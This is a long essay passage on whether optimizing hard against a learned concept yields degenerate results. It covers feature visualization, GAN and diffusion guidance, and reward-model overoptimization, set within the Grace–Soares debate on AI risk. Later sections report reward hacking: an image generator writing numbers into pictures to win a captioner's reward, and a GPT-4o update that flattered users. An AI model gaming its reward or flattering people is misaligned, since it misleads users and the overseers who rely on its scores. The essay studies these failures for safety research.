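Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use no learned prior. The researchers represented each image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and scaled the waves so that fine detail would not build up too fast. They optimized each image over 2,560 steps while randomly shifting it, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and resizing it by up to 5 per cent. With these constraints, units that would otherwise have produced noise produced images of dog fur, eyes or balls.

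Rewriting the image as waves changes the path of the search but not which image has the highest activation. Olah and his colleagues could not tell whether the rewriting only sped up the search or also led it to a different kind of image, and the activation was still rising after many more steps. Their pictures therefore show where a limited search stopped, and a more powerful optimizer might reach something less recognizable.

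An AI that built physical objects would face a version of the transformation constraint anyway if its concept had to apply from many angles and distances. Meeting that constraint would not ensure that it built the right kind of object. Goh and colleagues mention a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier reliably labels as a rifle from every viewpoint.

Newer networks needed different constraints. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that Olah's method fails on modern image classifiers no matter how many transformations are added. On a vision transformer, a newer design than GoogLeNet, it produced images with far more fine detail than photographs have, which they did not find with older networks such as LeNet. Goh and colleagues also had trouble making feature visualization work on the largest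 CLIP models and could not identify why. Greater capability evidently did not make a network's top-scoring images easier to recognize, although this may be partly due to flaws in the search for those images.

Fel and colleagues solved the problem by fixing each wave at its average strength in ImageNet photographs, so that the search could change only how the waves line up. This was enough to produce recognizable pictures, such as one of a white shark. An average over all of ImageNet contains almost no information about the shape of a shark, so the shape must come mainly from the classifier. The constraint makes the picture look more like a photograph. If these results carry over to an AI's concept of a person, the concept could contain a lot of accurate information about people, but a search for the highest score could still find something other than a person unless a constraint also kept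 it close to ordinary cases.

### Units that respond to people

GoogLeNet has a unit that responds to photographs of people's faces but not much to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's units for people are more abstract. One responds to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated this unit to different degrees. More than 90% of those that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The existing images that activate the unit most strongly are therefore mostly good instances of its concept, which counts against the third premise.

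By contrast, a CLIP unit for East Africa activates most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols, while its medium activations mostly concern people's ethnicity. This isn't a mistake, since a flag can reasonably represent a region. But an AI that cared about East Africans and used this unit as its concept of them would rank a flag above a person. In both studies the researchers ranked existing images, so the results provide little evidence about an image made by optimization.

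CLIP's happiness unit responds both to smiles and to words like "joy", so an image optimized to activate it may mix the two or show only one. To get faces, Goh and colleagues trained a small classifier on CLIP's lower layers to tell photographs of faces from other photographs, and used it to steer the optimization. The emotion units then produced smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces. The expressions came from the units, but the faces appeared partly because the classifier steered the optimization toward them.

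### How much the pictures reveal

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimized pictures help people predict a network's activations. Ten volunteers looked at example images for a channel in GoogLeNet and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimized pictures made with Olah's method, and 92% of the time when they were real photographs. Without examples, the volunteers did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

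In a second experiment, 23 volunteers were 65% accurate when shown a single optimized picture and 73% accurate when shown a single photograph. Experts did no better than other people. The researchers had chosen new photographs with very high or very low activations to make the task as easy as possible, so accuracy would probably be lower for typical photographs. Even so, the optimized pictures clearly share something with the photographs that activate a channel, unlike an arbitrary pattern.

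A single optimized picture can also suggest the wrong concept. One channel in *Feature Visualization* seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and his colleagues made several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had a furry texture. The channel also responded to a photograph of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an optimized picture gets its score in the same way as a photograph by comparing activations in each layer of an ordinary GoogLeNet. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for an optimized picture of a cat differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. A picture that looks to people like a distorted cat can therefore get a high "cat"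 score through largely different processing from that of a cat photograph.

The same researchers altered networks so that optimized pictures had nothing to do with how the networks processed photographs. In one version, they added a detector that distinguished optimized pictures from photographs with 99.5% accuracy, and used it to switch between two units. The resulting unit responded to feathers in photographs, but optimizing an image to activate it produced a picture of a donut. After they did this throughout the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

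Another version needed no detector, because optimized pictures usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues gave each unit in a layer an extra term:

new activation = old activation + max(0, r(x) − t)

Here r(x) is the response of an added filter and t is a threshold that photographs do not reach, so the extra term is zero for photographs but can dominate for optimized pictures. With this term added, all 512 units in the layer yielded nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

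The large difference in activation is good evidence for the third premise, at least for image networks. Optimized pictures usually score far higher than real photographs, even under constraints that make them recognizable. The altered networks are also a working example of Yudkowsky's point in *Magical Categories*, since two networks can treat ordinary photographs alike and have completely different maxima. However, the researchers created that difference deliberately, so we can't infer from it how much the maxima of two normally trained networks differ.

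Geirhos and colleagues also considered someone who knows a network's highest and lowest scores and the inputs that produce them. They proved that, without further assumptions, no method of predicting the network's score on other inputs can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between those two scores. A bizarre maximum therefore would not prove that an AI misunderstood people in ordinary situations.

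### Amplified concepts in language models

A search for high-scoring text has to change words or pieces of words instead of pixels. Goh and colleagues ran such a search with the half of CLIP that processes captions. They picked a unit on the image side, and a program repeatedly altered a caption to match it better. For the happiness unit, one result began "love a smile like this" and ended in a nonsense word. Another combined "smile" and "happiness" with the invented word "unknownlaughselfie".

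The researchers selected their examples from a set of 28, so these are probably among the more readable results. The examples are on topic, but nobody would write them. They are also about smiling, and Goh and colleagues caution that the emotion units respond to outward cues that may not match what anyone feels. Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar objection to Hibbard's proposal.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They trained a second network to rewrite the activations of one of the model's middle layers as a sum:

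x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Here x is the list of activations and b is a fixed starting point. Each d is a direction that represents one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. The largest version had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a time.

One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations in ordinary text were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. But as with the Trump unit, the highest-scoring ordinary inputs are the clearest instances of the concept.

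Researchers can also set a feature's strength by hand while the model writes. *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up, which Anthropic made available to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* reports that when researchers raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

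If the amplification is too strong, the model's writing gets worse. In tests on social bias that Anthropic published in October 2024, steering between −5 and 5 on the scale used, which the researchers called a "sweet spot", did not significantly harm the model's abilities. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes a similar experiment that amplified the concept of the Eiffel Tower in an open model. The best strength was about half the size of the layer's typical activation, and the useful range was narrow. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which tested an automatic steering tool on another Llama model, also found that steering often made the text less coherent.

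In these experiments, researchers amplify a feature, and the model then chooses likely words under that influence. Nobody searches for the text that would activate the feature most, so the experiments do not maximize a concept in the sense the argument needs. They are closer to tilted sampling, in which the model's ordinary distribution still keeps the output fluent when the amplification is moderate. Golden Gate Claude kept writing about a recognizable bridge, but the bridge crowded out whatever the user had asked about. An AI whose concern for people were amplified in the same way would probably fail by becoming obsessed with people, rather than by replacing them with something unrecognizable.

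No published experiments from 2025 or 2026 appear to maximize a language model's concept of "human" or "wellbeing" and check whether people recognize the result. Amplifying such a feature during a conversation would not be enough. A closer test would be to search descriptions of possible futures for the one that the concept scores highest, and compare its score with those of descriptions of real people living well.

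## The dispute over the most face-like image

The exchange between Grace and Soares grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier argument that human values are fragile, because an AI that lacked just one of them, such as boredom, could produce a worthless future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that this only shows what happens when part of human values is missing entirely. Human faces are fragile by that standard too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but networks that learn faces from photographs do learn to include noses.

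Grace's evidence was thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows computer-generated faces. She reproduced eight without picking out the good ones, and wrote that almost none of the site's faces are blatantly abnormal. She had once seen one made of neon green goo, but guessed developers could make such failures very rare. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but Grace thought a network trained on a lot of data would make much smaller errors.

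Grace called the distance between human values and the values an AI learns d. This distance would be larger if the AI had too few training examples, or if it only pretended to have the intended values during training, in which case its real values could be almost anything. If developers avoided such pretending, Grace found it plausible that d would be very small. It would not have to be zero, because people's values also differ from one another. She wrote that if an AI learned her values as well as networks learn faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

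Soares replied on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally face-like image looks human." Grace's faces were samples, and Soares was asking about the image with the highest score. His remark assumes that a dangerous AI would maximize, which Grace had questioned earlier in her essay. She pointed out that exact maximization takes too much computation for any physical system, so real systems only approximate it, some very loosely. A robot built from a huge number of if-then rules could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to make it tidy. Customers also have a reason to buy other kinds of systems if maximizers tend to cause damage.

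Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed the essay in a recorded conversation, which Fernandez did not know would be published. Fernandez put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 60 or 70 per cent, perhaps higher, yet thought the face analogy was the best part of the essay. Erdil was less worried than Grace, yet thought it was among the weakest. He thought the relevant question was whether anyone would trust a face-generating network enough to connect it to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. Fernandez said he would trust it to draw a face even if the whole world depended on the drawing. Erdil replied that drawing faces was what the network had been trained to do.

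### What a GAN learns about faces

The kind of face generator that Erdil had in mind is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator looks at a picture x, which may be a photograph or the generator's work, and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is a photograph. Training alternates between two steps:

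1. A program holds the generator fixed and adjusts the discriminator to tell photographs from generated pictures more accurately.
2. The program holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator so that its pictures receive higher values of D.

After training, a user makes a face by feeding new random numbers to the generator. This process doesn't use the discriminator or search for a high score.

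The GAN's knowledge of faces is therefore split between the generator, which samples from a learned distribution, and the discriminator, which gives each picture a score, D. Testing Soares's remark on a GAN would require searching for the picture with the highest D. Erdil was fairly sure that this picture would not look like a face to people, but did not know whether anyone had tried the search. No one appears to have published the result of running it on a trained face discriminator, so both sides were predicting the outcome.

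Erdil had some indirect evidence. If a generator keeps training against a discriminator that no longer changes, it eventually exploits a defect in the discriminator and produces pictures that the discriminator accepts but that are obviously wrong to people. Erdil had also heard a talk about designing proteins with a network trained to predict a protein's properties from its structure. Searching for the structure with the best predicted property produced garbage.

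However, a discriminator is a poor stand-in for the concept of a face. Let p(x) be the probability of picture x among photographs, and g(x) its probability among the generator's pictures. In the original version of GAN training, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

An ordinary portrait that is equally common in both groups gets a D of 0.5. If the generator rarely draws people with a hand over their mouth, so that such pictures are 99 times as common among the photographs, they get 0.99. Even a perfect discriminator would then score a half-hidden face higher than a clear one, because its score is higher for images that the generator makes too rarely. For television static, p and g are both practically zero, so training barely affects D. If a search had returned static, Grace could fairly have answered that nobody had trained the discriminator to tell faces from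 everything else.

The ImageNet classifiers that Nguyen and Simonyan used are a better test because they learned to recognize categories. Searches on those networks often returned unrecognizable images unless researchers added constraints. This result supports Soares's prediction more directly than anything known about GANs.

### How a diffusion model produces a face

By 2022, many popular image generators were diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to photographs, from a faint grain to nearly pure static, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network estimates.

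The network's estimate also gives the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable, but the process is designed to produce each picture about as often as it should occur under the learned distribution, rather than to find the most probable picture. The two results can differ greatly. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but nearly every actual sequence has around 60 heads.

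Something similar happens with pictures. Rafał Karczewski, Markus Heinonen and Vikas Garg (2024) developed a way to make diffusion models generate pictures that are much more probable under the model than ordinary samples. Many were cartoon-like drawings or blurry images, although the training data contained none.

This matters for the argument's third premise, that something other than a typical instance gets the top score. The coin's most probable sequence is very unusual even though its probabilities are exactly right. Similarly, if an AI measured how human something is by its probability, the highest-scoring example could be atypical even if the AI had learned the distribution perfectly. But a cartoon of a person is still recognizable, so it would count as a facsimile rather than a degenerate maximum like static.

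### Raising the guidance strength

Users usually want a picture of something in particular, so developers steer diffusion models with a technique called guidance. In classifier guidance, a second network estimates P(c|x), the probability that a picture x belongs to category c. Each step then moves the picture in the direction

∇log p(x) + w·∇log P(c|x)

Here ∇ means the change to the pixels that raises the quantity after it fastest, and w is the guidance strength. The sum points towards pictures that are more probable under

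q(x) ∝ p(x)·P(c|x)^w = p(x)·exp(w·log P(c|x))

This is tilted sampling, as with the learned priors in feature visualization, but β is 1/w instead of 1. At w = 10, the pressure is therefore ten times as strong. Suppose two pictures are equally probable under p, and the classifier gives one 90% confidence and the other 50%. The first is 1.8 times as likely to be the result at w = 1, and 1.8^10, or about 357, times as likely at w = 10. The program applies guidance at every noise level, so its pictures only approximately follow q.

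Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol (2021) tested classifier guidance on ImageNet, first with a model trained on photographs without category labels. At a guidance strength of 1, the classifier assigned the intended category a probability of about 50%, but the pictures did not look like that category. At a strength of 10, the probability was close to 100% and the pictures did look like it. In this case, guiding the model more strongly toward the learned concept produced better examples of it.

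They also guided a model trained with labels and measured the results in three ways. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real photographs. Recall is roughly the share of real photographs that resemble something the model generates, so it indicates variety. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of generated pictures with the whole set of photographs, and a lower score is better.

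| Guidance strength | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.94 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.59 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.11 |

The strongest guidance produced the most realistic individual pictures but cut their variety by about half. An AI that chose futures this way might keep recognizable people but lose most of the differences between them.

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans (2022) noted that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it. In their version of guidance, which needs no separate classifier, one network estimates the noise with and without the category label, and the program exaggerates the difference. Stronger guidance again increased fidelity and reduced variety, and strongly guided pictures had oversaturated colours. The team behind Google's image generator Imagen (2022) reported that strong guidance made pictures match their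 captions better but look unnatural. They traced the unnatural look to pixel values outside the range found in the training pictures, and limiting those values reduced the problem.

None of these experiments increased the optimization pressure enough to produce static instead of a face. That would probably take an extremely high setting, because a classifier's confidence has a maximum and static could score only slightly higher than a good photograph.

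### Would a planner maximize?

A commenter who read the conversation objected that nobody would use the design Erdil was attacking, which freezes a discriminator and then optimizes against it. The commenter argued that diffusion models do not have the instability Erdil described in GANs. A larger generator trained on more data makes more realistic pictures, and a better recognizer steers them more accurately towards what the user wants. The commenter granted that turning up the guidance can produce bizarre images, but compared this to building a great AI and then deliberately crippling it.

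The objection extends to AI systems that act. In a diffusion planner, x is a plan, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and the planner samples from plans likely to reach a target. It never searches for the plan that its recognizer rates highest. The commenter thought that excessive guidance would produce an unrealistic plan that would fail. The dangerous case would be a powerful generator combined with a recognizer too weak to tell good plans from bad ones. With images, this would be like asking for a happy child and getting a highly realistic image of a corpse.

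This would weaken the prediction that an AI would want something no person could recognize. It would weaken the prediction that an AI would fail to keep actual people less, since a realistic plan for the wrong thing can succeed. If the AI's recognizer could not distinguish a community of people from a community of convincing imitations, the planner could choose the imitations without any extreme search.

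Erdil replied that people don't maximize the discriminator because they know it would fail, and that this was the point of the example. It illustrates the danger of connecting a powerful optimizer to a model that is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. A GAN or a diffusion model used in the normal way only reproduces a learned distribution. An AI that learned the distribution of human actions might work faster and more cheaply than people, but it would repeat their mistakes and would not find plans they would never have thought of. Developers who wanted better results would have to add a search for them, and the original problem would return.

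The commenter answered that a planner could also learn from futures simulated by its own model of the world, so it would not be limited to what humans do. This weakens Erdil's argument about capability, but it could also undermine tilted sampling, which protects ordinary outcomes only if strange ones are improbable under p. If p comes from simulations of everything an AI might do, strange outcomes may be much less rare. In the earlier example with the community, the doll and the noise pattern, the community was by far the most likely outcome at β = 1. If the noise pattern's probability under p were one in a thousand instead of one in a billion, it would be more than 160 times as likely as the community at the same β.

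Imitation is also less limiting than Erdil's description suggests. Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, studied planners that learn to imitate recorded behaviour and then join pieces of different recordings into new sequences. They found that this ability depends on design choices such as the network's architecture, the amount and augmentation of training data, and whether the planner revises its plan as it goes. Such a planner can do something nobody demonstrated from start to finish, without maximizing a learned estimate of long-term reward. But the parts of the new sequence are still familiar, so this falls short of the inventions people expect of a superintelligence.

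Some developers add a reward to diffusion planners, so these planners are not always pure imitators. In *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues adjusted driving planners according to how safe, efficient and comfortable the results were. They covered eight kinds of driving conditions in two separate software systems. Any improvement was no larger than the variation between training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers. This result does not show what stronger pressure from a reward would do.

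Another participant in the discussion thought diffusion planners were the wrong thing to look at, because someone who wants to optimize very hard would use a method like Monte Carlo tree search. This method explores many possible sequences of moves and focuses on the promising ones. It is much better at finding rare, highly rewarding options, but when it relies on a learned model of the world, it also finds places where the model is wrong. The first commenter replied that tree search would not scale to general intelligence and that something closer to diffusion planning would. These are forecasts about how people will build future systems, and the image experiments don't show which is right.

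### Rare errors and checks by eye

Erdil also had an argument that applies to sampling. Suppose a face generator fails once in a million pictures. A user who gets a bad face loses nothing, and the developers can use the failure to improve the generator. But an AI in control of something important might do irreversible damage the first time it failed, even if it performed well on average. If its chance of a catastrophic error were one in a million per decision, and the errors were independent, then over a million decisions it would have about a 63% chance of making at least one such error.

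Fernandez replied that he would be delighted with an error rate of one in a million. He had been imagining superintelligences whose every action served a horrible goal, and found one that was nearly always right far less frightening. Erdil thought most failures were more likely to distort some important human values, or give them the wrong weight, than to leave a future with no value at all. Rare errors are a good reason not to trust a system when the stakes are high, but they do not show that it would prefer facsimiles.

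Fernandez, responding to Erdil, described another weakness of the face analogy, and the two agreed on it. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a human face, but they are much worse at judging whether a plan would lead to a good world, because it may have consequences they don't foresee. Fernandez gave the example of checking that a diamond is still in a room. Many situations would look like success to a person even though the diamond was gone. If people's judgements supply the training examples, an AI might learn what people would approve of instead of what is good.

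The commenter saw some grounds for optimism because networks could recognize objects in pictures very accurately long before they could generate realistic ones. Judging plans might likewise turn out to be easier than inventing them, and developers could keep retraining the judge as the planner improves and test both in simulations. Erdil thought the step from familiar to unfamiliar situations would be much larger for a general intelligence than for an image generator. Even an excellent recognizer needs someone to supply correct judgements, which people can do at a glance for faces.

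Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered Grace's essay point by point, arguing that existing work already deals with her objections or that a slightly different version of the case for AI risk avoids them. They also thought that current alignment techniques would probably not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The strength of the face analogy depends on which version of the case it is meant to answer. It is a strong reply to the claim that machine learning cannot capture something as complicated as human values, but a much weaker reply to the claim that a network could learn those values well from examples and still give its highest score to something terrible.

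By the end, Erdil and the commenter disagreed less than they first seemed to. Erdil wrote that the ability of networks to learn complicated functions had never been the reason for concern, and the commenter had already granted that enough guidance produces bizarre images. On both accounts, learning a concept is different from having one that withstands a search for its highest score. Grace's faces are good evidence that networks can learn the concept, but they don't show whether it would withstand such a search, or whether an AI that cared about people would ever search that hard.

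## Optimizing against learned models of what people like

Fernandez and Erdil agreed that people judge faces far better than they judge plans. Companies that build language models face a mild form of this problem, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They train a network called a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is a learned concept of what people like, and developers optimize against it in practice.

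### How a reward model works

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. They started with a model that imitated human-written summaries, and then took three steps:

1. They showed people pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better, collecting about 65,000 comparisons.
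2. They trained a reward model that reads a post x and a summary y and returns a single number, r(x, y).
3. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the summarizer's weights, so that it became more likely to write summaries with high scores.

In the second step, training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the summary the person preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the predicted odds that a person would prefer the first summary. A lead of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. Only gaps matter, so the score has no built-in ceiling, unlike a classifier's confidence.

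In the third step, the summarizer receives the reward

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

where π₀ is the original model's probability of writing y and π is the current model's. On average, the logarithm equals the KL divergence between the two models, the measure of distance used earlier to explain tilted sampling. Perfect training would in fact produce tilted sampling, with π₀ as the ordinary distribution.

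Moderate optimization worked well. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the human-written summaries. But when Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early reward model, weakening the penalty each time, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. This is overoptimization, pushing a learned score so far that the quality it stood for falls.

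### A gold model in place of people

Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

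They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original model is then

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without any penalty for leaving the original model.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score R:

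Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the β in tilted sampling. R is zero for the original model, and one unit of R is one standard deviation of the gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

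### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning. All the improvement has disappeared at the point where the bracket in each formula equals zero. The example values below are invented.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
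| Back to zero at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| Example values | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Peak in the example | d = 2.5, KL = 6.25, score 1.25 | d ≈ 4.5, KL ≈ 20, score ≈ 1.8 |
| Zero in the example | d = 5, KL = 25 | d ≈ 12.2, KL ≈ 148 |

For any values of α and β, the gold score returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. In the example, best-of-n peaks when the proxy chooses among about 1,400 answers, but undoing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n is therefore hard to push that far in practice. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

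Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small drop in β matters a lot because β appears in an exponent. If β fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak would move from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106, and the gold score at the peak would rise from 1.8 to 3.1. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

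The size of the language model being optimized mattered much less than the size of the judge. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion weights. The larger model started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The greater effect of the judge's size is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that better concepts will make AI systems safer. However, neither model could deliberately manipulate its judge, and the researchers warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

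The gold model is itself a learned concept and can be wrong about people. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy chose the correct answer, "A sponge". With n = 100, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model scored much lower. With n = 30,000, it chose a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

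### When a penalty for distance protects

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in the true score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the true score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never declines.

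Developers usually try to prevent this with a penalty on KL divergence, as Stiennon and his colleagues did. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that whether the penalty can work depends partly on how common very large errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper models the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An error is light-tailed if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as with the normal distribution, which roughly describes people's heights. It is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, as with stock market returns.

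Suppose a model gives answers whose error exceeds t with probability 1/t, and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average error by about 1 or more, whatever the size of t. If such answers originally had a tiny probability q, the KL divergence from the original model is roughly (1/t) · log(1/(tq)). The table lists this divergence for a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one, the Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

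| Error exceeds | How often | KL cost, normal | KL cost, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.013 |

As a model exploits rarer and larger errors in the proxy score, the KL divergence from the original model needed for each added point of average score grows if the errors are normally distributed, but shrinks if they are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the original in KL terms, even though they may be no more useful. They did not show that training would find these models.

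They also proved that optimizing an imperfect score harder, by weakening the penalty, makes the true value grow without limit. This holds if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A chatbot that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. A stronger search might have found sequences with even higher scores.

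If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the decline Gao found. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because the errors depend on an answer's true quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and only mediocre answers, within one standard deviation of the average, have any error. Almost all the highest-scoring answers are then mediocre, even though excellent ones exist. If bad answers had the largest errors instead, optimizing for the score would lower quality.

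An AI's concept of a person could easily have errors of this kind. The concept would be most accurate for people, since the training data contain so many of them, and least accurate for strange objects that are worth nothing to anyone. In that case, a light-tailed error distribution would not protect people.

In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Stopping early helps only if someone knows when to stop, which developers can learn by having people or a gold model score the outputs. An AI that optimized its own preference would have no such reason to stop, because by its own standard the result would still be improving.

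### What overoptimized outputs look like

Stiennon and his colleagues published eight summaries by a model that they had optimized far past the peak. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The others follow much the same pattern. Somebody stubbornly does something, this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the writer begs for help. Six of the eight mention an attempted compromise, but none of the human-written summaries do.

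The researchers called these summaries low in quality but noted that they still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. Because a person can still recognize what was intended, the summaries fit Soares's word "distorted" better than the comparison with television static. But the model had started out writing fluent English, and a weak penalty still applied. A search over arbitrary strings of letters might have produced stranger text.

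*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where a model learned to earn high reward without doing the task. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was trained on requests for a certain number of animals. A second model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the request. The generator learned to write the number into the picture, as in one image with "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

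Written words also misled CLIP, but researchers had added those words on purpose. In the turtle experiment, the generator received only scores, with no instruction to write anything. Roughly legible text was presumably easier to learn than the right number of turtles, much as mannequins would be easier for Yudkowsky's AI to make than happy people. The picture still shows turtles, so the result is an imitation of the right answer rather than an unrecognizable pattern.

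Black and colleagues also rewarded pictures for staying large when compressed, and the generator ended up producing noise. This is only limited evidence about maximizing learned concepts, because file size is not a learned concept and noise, which really is hard to compress, was a correct answer. When the reward instead came from LLaVA's assessment of pictures of animals doing things such as washing dishes, training made the pictures match the requests much better, though they also became more like cartoons. The researchers used no KL penalty. Instead, they inspected the results and picked the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

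Overoptimization has also affected ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The answers were fluent and many users liked them, so the problem was harder to notice than bad spelling or a wrong count. An AI that wanted human approval might go wrong in the same way, by keeping people around and telling them whatever they liked to hear.

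### Newer reward models

Some later methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization.

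Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion weights, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. According to their theory, the gain grows roughly as

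√min(log M, K)

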